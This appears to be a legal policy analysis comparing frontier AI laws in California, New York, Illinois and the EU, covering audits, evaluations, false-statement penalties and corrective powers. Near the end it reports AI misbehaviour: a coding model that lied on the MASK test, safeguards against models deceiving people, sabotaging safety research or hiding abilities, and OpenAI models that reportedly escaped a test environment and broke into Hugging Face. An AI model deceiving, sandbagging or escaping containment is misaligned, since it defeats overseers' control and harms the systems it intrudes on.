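New York's rulemaking clause gives its regulator the most room to add reporting duties. The office may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that they would advance safety and transparency. The statute's examples include information after a critical safety incident and the transmission of frameworks to the office. Requiring more information after an incident would fix the problem of the thin initial report, and the office might also be able to require developers to answer its questions. But a rule takes time to write and would normally bind every developer it covers, so the office couldn't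 use it to question one company about a doubtful test at short notice. California's emergency office can make regulations only to designate substitute federal standards, and the Illinois act contains no general rulemaking clause.

State officials may have other ways to get information from companies. Attorneys general commonly have subpoena powers under general laws for investigating suspected violations, and all three statutes leave existing remedies in place. But if an official at the Office of Emergency Services finds an incident report puzzling and suspects nothing illegal, SB 53 gives them no right to ask the company what happened next.

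SB 1047 would have gone somewhat further than the enacted laws. The Attorney General could have requested the unredacted audit report as well as the unredacted protocol, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to provide records of their customers' use on request. Developers would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, although the bill didn't give the Attorney General an express right to see them. These rights covered particular documents rather than any information an official might need.

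One advantage of a list is that companies know in advance what they must disclose, and officials can't burden a company they dislike with endless questions. A list also works when the receiving office has little technical expertise, which may well be true of an agency whose main job is emergency management. Most importantly, published documents let researchers, journalists and competitors question the companies, and some of them understand the models better than the officials do.

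Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request information from providers of general-purpose AI models, and it must keep their answers confidential. This power is of little use unless the AI Office's staff know what to ask. A law that lists what companies must disclose covers only what legislators thought of when they wrote it, and officials can't add to the list. Regulators can combine the two methods across borders, since the AI Office's staff can read the frameworks that California requires companies to publish and use them to decide what to ask.

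## Audits and model evaluations: powers to check the explanation

Anything a developer publishes, files or tells an official is its own account of its work. An outsider can check that account through an audit or a model evaluation. An audit compares what the company did with what it promised or what the law requires, mostly by going through its records. A model evaluation tests the model itself.

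An audit and a model evaluation can give conflicting results. In the earlier example of the company whose biological-weapon test may be too easy, an auditor could confirm that the company ran the test, recorded the result accurately and did what its framework promised. The audit would find no problem, and any weakness in the test would show only when somebody gave the model a harder one.

Illinois requires audits, and the EU AI Act allows model evaluations. California's SB 1047 would have required audits. In September 2026 the state enacted two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. Legislators removed audit clauses from drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

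### The Illinois audit

In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley describes the Illinois audit as a shift from disclosure to independent verification. However, the audit's scope is fairly narrow.

Every large frontier developer must hire a third party to audit it each year. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or after. The Illinois duty to publish a framework starts on the same day, so an auditor who began early in 2028 would have only a few weeks of compliance to examine.

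Law firms disagree about what the audit covers. Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describe it as an audit of compliance with the whole act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limit it to the provisions on frameworks. The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed supports the narrower reading, because the auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which is headed "Frontier AI framework".

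Besides the framework, that section covers the duties to publish transparency reports and to send the state summaries of internal-use assessments, as well as the ban on materially false or misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether a company reported every critical safety incident, and the state would struggle to discover unreported incidents on its own. However, the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor does check whether the company followed that description.

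The auditor doesn't judge the quality of the framework, so a developer that sets a reckless risk threshold and keeps to it complies. The audit comes closest to assessing safety when it checks for misleading statements, which the act bans. If a company's internal tests revealed a dangerous capability and its public report played that down, an auditor who had read both would have to record the discrepancy as a deviation from the act.

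The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company can require the auditor to read everything on its premises, without taking notes or making copies. "Materials" most naturally means documents, so an auditor who wanted to run new tests on the model might need the company's permission.

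The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail. DLA Piper points out that the act does not define "internal controls", and Latham & Watkins suggests they could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight and procedures for escalating serious incidents. The report must list the audit personnel, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain their methods.

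The state receives only a redacted copy of the audit report. The developer must also publish that copy with a high-level summary of the findings. The legislature exempted unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records law if the state obtains them, so it seems to have expected that officials might get the full version, perhaps during an investigation.

### SB 1047's planned audits

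SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, would have required annual audits from January 1, 2026, two years before Illinois. Its auditors would also have had a harder job. They would have checked compliance with the section containing the developer's main safety duties, including the duty to take reasonable care against critical harm and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. To do that, they would have had to judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough.

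This would have made the audits more useful but easier to dispute. Competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a company's care was reasonable, but seldom about whether it ran a test it had promised to run.

Under the bill, California's Government Operations Agency would have written binding rules on how to conduct audits and keep them independent, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Those rules weren't due until January 1, 2027, a year after the audits were to start, so the first auditors would have had only "best practices for auditors" to follow.

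SB 1047 would also have prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, and would have let the Attorney General seek civil penalties from auditors who broke its rules for auditors intentionally or recklessly. The Illinois act penalizes only developers, although general laws on fraud or negligence might apply to an auditor who does careless work.

### Evaluations under the EU AI Act

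Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do this to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the Commission's requests for information haven't produced enough to tell. It can also do this to investigate systemic risk at EU level, but only for models in the systemic-risk class. Such an investigation would typically follow a "qualified alert", in which the Act's scientific panel warns that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk.

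The AI Office can investigate a model that may pose a systemic risk without suspecting the provider of a breach, even if the provider's documentation is complete and correct.

The Commission can request access through an application programming interface (API), the connection that lets outside software use a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Through an ordinary API, evaluators would test the model as customers use it, with its safeguards on. To learn what it could do for someone who had stolen its weights or got around the safeguards, they would need a version without safeguards. The Act's wording seems broad enough to cover such a version, though a provider might contest that.

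A request for access takes much the same form as a request for information. The AI Office may again hold a structured dialogue first, this time about the provider's internal testing and safeguards.

The Commission can appoint independent experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. They must have expertise in general-purpose models and be independent of every AI provider. The Act leaves details such as how the Commission selects these experts to implementing rules.

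Illinois's audits will take place every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. In the EU, the AI Office decides whether to conduct an evaluation, so the power could go unused for years if the office lacked the staff or the will.

### California's two laws on auditors

California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments of AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI model to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit.

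SB 813 instead gives the state a way to recognize qualified assessors. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage their conflicts of interest and are not controlled by the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as misrepresentations, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

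The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version of the bill that would have created a commission to publish minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards. The enacted law has no such commission, so descriptions of the bill from before its final amendments can mislead.

AB 1405 imposes binding duties on auditors. According to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registered auditors must meet standards of independence and integrity, and give the company they audit a report that includes a signed statement that the auditor followed the law. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the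 case to the Attorney General.

AB 1405 will require a developer that wants a covered audit to use a registered auditor, but it does not require developers to have an audit. The registry may not cover the auditors of frontier models for some time. SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with "state law", and AB 1405, signed on the same day, probably uses the term in the same sense. In a California statute, "state law" would normally mean California law, so an audit done only to comply with Illinois law might not count. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, does not require an audit.

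### What happens after a bad finding

An auditor can't fine a developer or stop it from releasing a model. A critical finding therefore matters only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and the laws differ on who that is.

Suppose an Illinois auditor finds that a company skipped a safety test its framework promised. The Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty because the company failed to comply with its own framework. The emergency-management agency gets the same report but can't sue, and redactions may hide details the Attorney General needs to decide whether to sue. If the company ran the promised test but the test was too easy, the company has probably broken no rule. The auditor might recommend a better test, but the company could decline.

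The company also writes the public summary of the findings. If the company makes a critical report sound favourable, it could break the rule against misleading statements about its compliance. Customers may also react to the published reports, which DLA Piper says could affect businesses that build tools on the audited models.

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have acted on either finding. A test that was too easy could have shown a lack of reasonable care, which was itself a violation under the bill, and the Attorney General could have sought a court order as well as money. The Attorney General could also have requested the unredacted audit report. A court judging reasonable care could have compared the developer's safety protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and a set of annual audit reports would have been good evidence for that comparison.

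The European Commission can have a model evaluated and act on the result. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission may demand that the provider take measures to reduce the risk, even if the provider has followed its own plan.

In California, the results of a voluntary assessment go to whoever paid for it. Verification organizations must report to the state every year on their methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to include findings about any particular model. If an assessor found that a company had broken its SB 53 framework, the Attorney General could sue, but neither the company nor the assessor would have a duty under SB 813 to tell the state.

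Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Developers therefore have a reason to get audited voluntarily, because a good report could help them show that they took care. But a company that expects a bad report has a reason not to commission one, because it might help the person suing.

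### The dispute over auditors

Few firms are obviously qualified to audit frontier developers. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to limit the number of eligible auditors considerably in the short term. Traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. Latham & Watkins suggests that companies in neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity auditing could build the expertise in time for 2028. The statute requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety, so an accounting firm could bring in specialists. AB 1405 also exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements if they meet certain conditions.

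The shortage affects more than audits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to manage risks while empowering public bodies to verify their claims. But SB 53 gives officials little power to verify anything, and the report acknowledges that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The contributors' later jobs show how small the field is. One has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports.

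Auditors' independence is hard to guarantee, partly because people move between jobs. The Illinois act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year if it dislikes the report. Few companies are above the threshold, so a specialist firm might depend heavily on one or two of them. The act also doesn't clearly prevent an auditor from selling the same developer other services, since a consulting contract may not amount to a financial interest in the company.

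Companies with registered securities also pay the accountants who certify their annual reports, and investors still find those audits useful. The comparison is limited, because those accountants have a regulator that can discipline them and Illinois has created none for AI auditors. California's AB 1405 comes closer to that model. It bars an auditor from taking on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. An earlier draft on CalMatters would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the digest of the enacted version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting one while taking part in the audit.

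The other dispute is over standards. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have long checked whether companies follow their own procedures, but there are no comparably settled methods for judging whether a test of a model's dangerous capabilities is adequate. Illinois partly avoids this problem because its auditors don't have to make that judgement. This narrow scope is the audit's main weakness as a check on safety, but it also makes the audit easier to carry out by 2028. An audit like the one in SB 1047 would depend much more on standards that don't yet exist.

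California may eventually supply some criteria that Illinois auditors could use. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency's criteria are due by January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois audit mandate starts, so the first Illinois auditors may not have them.

Other legislators are considering ways to combine mandatory audits with official approval of auditors. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". It would require the federal government to license and oversee verification organizations, which large frontier developers would hire as their auditors. Virginia has passed a law directing officials to study whether independent verification organizations would work there.

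## Penalties for false statements and broken commitments

Officials need a legal ground to act when an auditor, employee or journalist discovers that a developer's account of its safety work is wrong. The state laws let the Attorney General seek a fine from a large developer that misleads people about its risks or departs from its own framework, in addition to penalties for missing documents and unreported incidents.

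### What counts as a false statement

California's SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also prohibits a large frontier developer from making such a statement about how it implements its framework or whether it complies with it. New York's amended RAISE Act copies both prohibitions almost word for word.

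To win a case, the Attorney General would have to show that the developer made a statement on one of these subjects that was materially false or misleading. Neither statute defines "materially". In securities cases, courts ask whether a reasonable investor would probably have considered the fact important. Safety statements have no obvious equivalent of the investor. A court might ask what a customer or an official would consider important, and an official would care about some failed tests that a customer would ignore.

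The rule against false statements about catastrophic risk uses the statute's narrow definition of that term. A company that lied about how often its chatbot gives teenagers dangerous medical advice would probably break consumer law, but not this rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is a far higher threshold than SB 53 sets for catastrophic risk. A company could therefore truthfully say that a model poses no risk of severe harm under its own definition, even if the model posed a catastrophic risk under the statute. Whether the statement was misleading would depend on how clearly the company explained its term.

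SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements applies in any medium, including blog posts, interviews and confidential filings with the state. Unlike Rule 10b-5, SB 53 doesn't mention omissions. A report that described only the tests a model passed could still be misleading, but a developer that said nothing would not have made a statement. If the developer left out something the law requires it to publish, the state could sue over the incomplete document.

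Both laws exempt a developer's statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but careless claim is therefore not exempt, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive. Neither statute specifies who must prove good faith and reasonableness. Courts often place that burden on the party relying on an exception, which here would be the developer.

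Suppose outside testers got past a model's biological-weapon safeguards in three out of ten attempts, but the developer's report said the testers had found the safeguards effective. The statement concerns the management of catastrophic risk, and most readers would think differently of the model if they knew about the three successful attempts. The employee who wrote the report might have seen only a favourable summary and acted in good faith, but the developer would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable, because it had the full results.

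The defence is much stronger when experts disagree about what a test shows. A developer that ran a weak test, believed the result and reported it accurately could argue that many competent people would have drawn the same conclusion. The ban therefore works much better against companies that conceal or distort what they know than against companies that are too optimistic.

### The gap for smaller developers

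SB 53's penalties, in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, apply only to a "large frontier developer". New York's penalty section has the same limit. A smaller frontier developer that lied about its model's dangers would break both laws but owe no penalty under either section.

A new laboratory can spend hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money on training while its revenue is still too low for the penalty to apply. The statutes also use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a laboratory whose sales rose sharply in March would not face the penalty until the following January. Large groups can't avoid the penalty by using a small subsidiary, because their affiliates' revenue counts.

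California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That is a good reason to exempt them from writing long frameworks, but not from penalties for lying, since an honest company has to do almost nothing to avoid those penalties.

California's unfair competition law may fill part of the gap. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and courts have let plaintiffs use it against companies that break other statutes, so the Attorney General might use it against a small developer. The developer would argue that the legislature deliberately limited SB 53's penalty to large companies. Employees of a small developer who work on critical-safety risks could report the lie to the Attorney General and be protected from retaliation, because that part of SB 53 covers every frontier developer.

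New York also has a penalty for false information in the disclosure statement that large developers must file. The office in the Department of Financial Services can impose this penalty itself, after notice and a hearing, at $1,000 for each day that the company fails to correct the information, or $365,000 for a full year.

### Breaking one's own framework

The same section of SB 53 penalizes a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The state doesn't have to show that the developer made a false statement or that anyone was hurt. If a company commits in its framework to an outside test before every release and skips one, it has broken the law even if the model turns out to be harmless.

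The good-faith defence applies only to statements, so it doesn't cover a breach of the framework itself. A developer that honestly misread its own framework might escape a penalty for claiming to have complied, but could still owe one for the breach. Its honesty could reduce the amount, which depends on the severity of the violation. A developer that knowingly skipped the test and then announced that it had followed its framework would commit both violations.

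SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and does not expressly require publication before the change takes effect. A company could therefore relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the new framework four weeks later. The state could argue that the company had to follow the published version until it published a new one. That seems the better reading, since the duty to publish would otherwise mean little during those 30 days, but the statute does not settle the question.

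### The incentive to promise less

Each promise a developer makes in its framework gives it another way to break the law. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for most promises, so a careful lawyer would advise a developer to promise little and avoid exact numbers.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, Gallagher argues that this is already happening. Her main example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and supported SB 53. Anthropic had a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Gallagher describes the framework as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its core commitment to pause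 development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

Having two documents may protect Anthropic less than it appears to. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the state could argue that Anthropic's more detailed voluntary policy qualifies too. Anthropic could reply that the law binds a company only to the framework it publishes to comply with the law, and a court might well agree. Either way, the ban on misleading statements would apply if Anthropic falsely claimed to be following the voluntary policy, because it would be misleading people about how it manages catastrophic risk.

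Precise commitments are also the easiest to enforce. According to Gallagher, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a framework in August 2025 that barred deployment of a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 wasn't yet in force. Today the same conduct would give an Attorney General a very simple case, so companies have a reason not to commit to a specific number.

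Many frameworks commit a company to a safeguard only if its model has a certain capability, which also gives the company an incentive to conclude that the model lacks that capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", Gallagher reports, though he did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A legal penalty for missing the safeguard adds to the pressure to reach that conclusion.

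Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites for the opposing view, thinks SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best ones. He may be right about detailed technical rules, but the state could reduce the incentive without them by requiring more exact frameworks or by making companies responsible for weak plans. New York takes a small step toward more exact frameworks by requiring companies to describe "in detail how" they handle each topic.

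The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to implement their safety protocols as written. A developer with an undemanding protocol would have had a weaker claim to have taken reasonable care, and the bill's requirement for objective wording would have limited later arguments about what the protocol meant.

### Fines in Illinois, SB 1047 and the EU

Illinois uses the same penalty amounts as New York. Latham & Watkins put them at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue. The duty to publish and follow a framework doesn't begin until 2028, so Illinois can't penalize breaches of a framework before then.

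SB 1047 set much higher maximum penalties, but under much narrower conditions. Its main penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. It applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A company that skipped a promised test without causing harm or immediate danger would not have owed this penalty.

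SB 1047 also had a weaker rule on false statements, placed among its whistleblower protections. It prohibited false or materially misleading statements about the safety protocol only if they already violated California's competition laws or another state law, whereas SB 53 made false statements an offence in their own right. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could also have sought compensation, punitive damages and legal costs. Auditors and operators of large computing clusters would have faced separate penalties, starting at $50,000 and reaching up to $10 million in total for related violations.

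Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the relevant parts of the Act. It can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, refuses evaluators access to a model, or fails to take a measure the Commission has requested.

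The EU rule on misleading answers, in Article 101, applies to what a provider tells the Commission in response to a request, whereas SB 53's ban covers what a developer tells anyone. A misleading blog post would break SB 53 but not the EU rule. An EU provider can also be fined for an answer that is incomplete but not misleading.

Article 101 doesn't separately penalize a provider for breaking its own framework, and departing from the voluntary code of practice isn't automatically a violation of the Act. But a provider that ignored its framework would struggle to show that it was assessing and mitigating systemic risks, as Article 55 requires. Promising less wouldn't remove that duty, so providers in the EU have less incentive to write a framework that promises little. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

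In the American states, an Attorney General must sue and a court decides the main penalties. In the EU, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, hears its reply and sets the fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What one company could owe

The table shows the most a developer could owe for a single violation, or in a single fine in the EU, if it had $20 billion in worldwide turnover and had spent $500 million on computing power to train its newest model. That turnover is close to the annual rate that Gallagher reports for Anthropic in early 2026.

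| Law | What triggers the fine | Ceiling | This company | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Missing or non-compliant document, unreported incident, false statement, or breach of its own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| Amended RAISE Act (New York) | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
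| SB 315 (Illinois) | Violation of the act, including a breach of its own framework from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Violation that causes harm or theft, or an imminent risk to public safety | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $50 million, then $150 million | 0.25%, then 0.75% |
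| EU AI Act | Intentional or negligent breach, a misleading or missing answer, or refusal of access or of a requested measure | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $600 million | 3% |

The company earns $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, in about 26 minutes. It earns $600 million, the largest single fine the EU could impose on it, in about 11 days. To match that fine, California would have to prove 600 separate violations that each deserved the maximum, and New York would have to prove 201. The 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act lowered the penalty ceilings in the 2025 text.

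SB 1047 based its maximum fine on the computing power used to train the model rather than on the company's income. The bill priced that computing power at average market rates for cloud services, so a company with its own cheap data centres would not have faced a smaller maximum fine. But a developer that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power would have.

The EU caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the cap is more than 3% for any provider with turnover below €500 million. A provider with turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover. An American developer of about the same size would face no main penalty under the three state laws.

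Total penalties under the American laws could depend on how courts count violations, and SB 53 gives them almost no guidance. If a company puts the same misleading sentence in its framework, a press release and a report to the state, it may have committed one violation or three. Leaving the sentence online for a year might also count once or many times. New York's law explicitly sets a daily penalty for false disclosure statements but not for misleading safety claims, so a court there probably wouldn't count misleading safety claims by the day.

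New York's act doesn't specify whether a court must have ruled on an earlier violation before the higher maximum for a "subsequent" violation applies. Suppose the company in the example skips a promised test, claims in its transparency report that it ran the test, and repeats the claim in a confidential summary to the state. If a New York court counted the second and third violations as subsequent, the maximum would be $7 million, compared with $3 million in California. If all three states sued in 2028 and won the maximum penalties, with Illinois counting violations as New York did, the total would be $17 million, which the company earns in about seven and a half hours.

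The EU ceiling applies to the fine as a whole, not to each false answer. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so a long-running deception should draw a larger fine than a single careless answer. Fines will often be far below the ceiling.

A $1 million penalty is too small to affect a decision about releasing a major model. Gallagher makes the same point by comparing it with OpenAI's valuation, which she gives as $730 billion. But a lawsuit has other consequences, which probably deter large developers more than the fine does. The state could obtain internal documents, and a court finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk would probably worry customers and investors. If the company made the same false claim while selling shares, it could also face liability under Rule 10b-5.

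### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of a developer's duty to follow its own framework began on February 5, 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described it as the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

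The Midas Project publicly alleged that this classification should have triggered additional safeguards to prevent a model from going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. Nolan reports no formal filing with the state.

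OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53, based on its reading of its own framework. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that High cybersecurity capability alone required the safeguards. The company said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

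OpenAI acknowledged a weakness in this defence in the system card. It did not have robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out by typing computer commands. A spokesperson told Nolan that the substitute tests, together with the judgement of internal experts, supported the company's conclusion. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also read the framework and did not find it ambiguous.

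SB 53's two offences apply differently to these facts, and the case for a misleading statement looks weak. The system card announced that OpenAI was activating the safeguards associated with High capability, but it also disclosed that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use, which checks activity only after the fact, was not adequate for the formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. Because OpenAI published both the shortcoming and its own interpretation, it has a reasonable claim to good faith.

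The case that OpenAI broke its framework is stronger, because the good-faith defence doesn't apply and OpenAI conceded that its words could support the critics' reading. OpenAI could still win by persuading a court that its interpretation was right. It could also dispute whether the Preparedness Framework is the document that SB 53 binds it to follow. Press coverage is inconsistent on this point. In February, Nolan described the commitments as legally binding in California, but in July, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, called the framework a voluntary commitment.

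Under SB 1047, a court would also have had to ask whether the protocol was clear enough for an outsider to tell if the developer had followed it. Admitting that it was ambiguous could have weakened the developer's case. But the bill's percentage-based penalties would have applied only if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. She wrote that the penalties could reach millions of dollars. Penalties that large would require a court to find more than one violation.

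The dispute resurfaced in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that those models clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's February explanation could not excuse missing safeguards for them, Nolan reported. The break-in weakens any similar defence for the later models, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

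In September the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised for its Astra release, including one on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that is right, the state would have to establish what OpenAI had promised to publish and whether it did, but it wouldn't have to settle what "in conjunction with" means.

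The state has announced no penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI that grew out of the Hugging Face break-in. In November the Attorney General sued the company, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. No court has decided how freely SB 53 lets a developer interpret its own promises.

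## Powers to demand corrective measures

A regulator needs corrective powers to make a company run a safety test it skipped, because a fine alone doesn't require the company to run it. Among the enacted frontier AI laws, only the EU AI Act expressly gives a public body such power over how a company manages its models' risks. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court for an order. The three enacted state statutes provide only for penalties, so an attorney general who wanted more would have to rely on other laws.

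### From talks to a formal request

The EU's process usually starts with talks that have no legal force. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" between the AI Office and providers as a "first tool of choice". The AI Office held these talks during the year before it gained its enforcement powers, and plans to continue them, perhaps more intensively. Rejecting a suggestion during the talks doesn't itself break the Act. But since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to use its formal powers when talks fail, so providers have more reason to take its suggestions seriously.

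Article 93 of the EU AI Act formally empowers the European Commission to "request" measures from providers "where necessary and appropriate". Article 93(1)(a) covers measures to comply with the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models, and 93(1)(b) covers measures to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can also stop a release by requesting that a provider restrict or withdraw a model.

The company whose biological-weapon test may be too easy might defend the test in informal talks, and the Commission might then appoint independent experts to evaluate the model under Article 92. If the experts find that the model gives beginners serious help with a dangerous pathogen, the Commission can probably show "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", which is the condition for requesting mitigation measures. The Commission doesn't have to show that the company broke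 a rule, misled anyone or caused harm. American vehicle recalls work in a similar way.

This power is slow to use because, under Article 93(1)(b), the concern has to come from an evaluation under Article 92. A leaked test result or an alarming passage in the company's own model report isn't enough by itself, though either could give the AI Office a reason to start an evaluation.

### Commitments the Commission can make binding

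Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the model has systemic risk, the provider can offer commitments in the dialogue to reduce that risk. The company in the example might offer to put stronger filters on questions about pathogens and to check the identity of users who need fuller answers. The Commission may then issue a decision that makes the commitments binding and declares that it has no further grounds for action.

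This arrangement works much like a settlement. The provider proposes the measures and gets the case closed, while the Commission gets an enforceable promise without imposing its own solution. Article 93 mentions commitments only in connection with the structured dialogue, so if the AI Office skipped the dialogue, the provider would lose its chance to settle this way.

Under SB 53, a California developer can change the promises in its framework whenever it likes, but an EU provider couldn't release itself from a commitment that the Commission had made binding.

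The Act is less clear about what happens if a provider breaks a commitment. Article 101, which sets out the grounds for fines, covers breaches of the Act and refusals to take a requested measure, but doesn't separately list broken commitments. The Commission could treat the broken commitment as a breach of the Act, or formally request the same measures and fine the provider for refusing. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments into account when it sets a fine.

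### A gap in Article 93

Article 93(1)(a) lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 but doesn't mention Article 55. Article 53 mostly requires documents, namely technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to test them, mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and secure them against theft.

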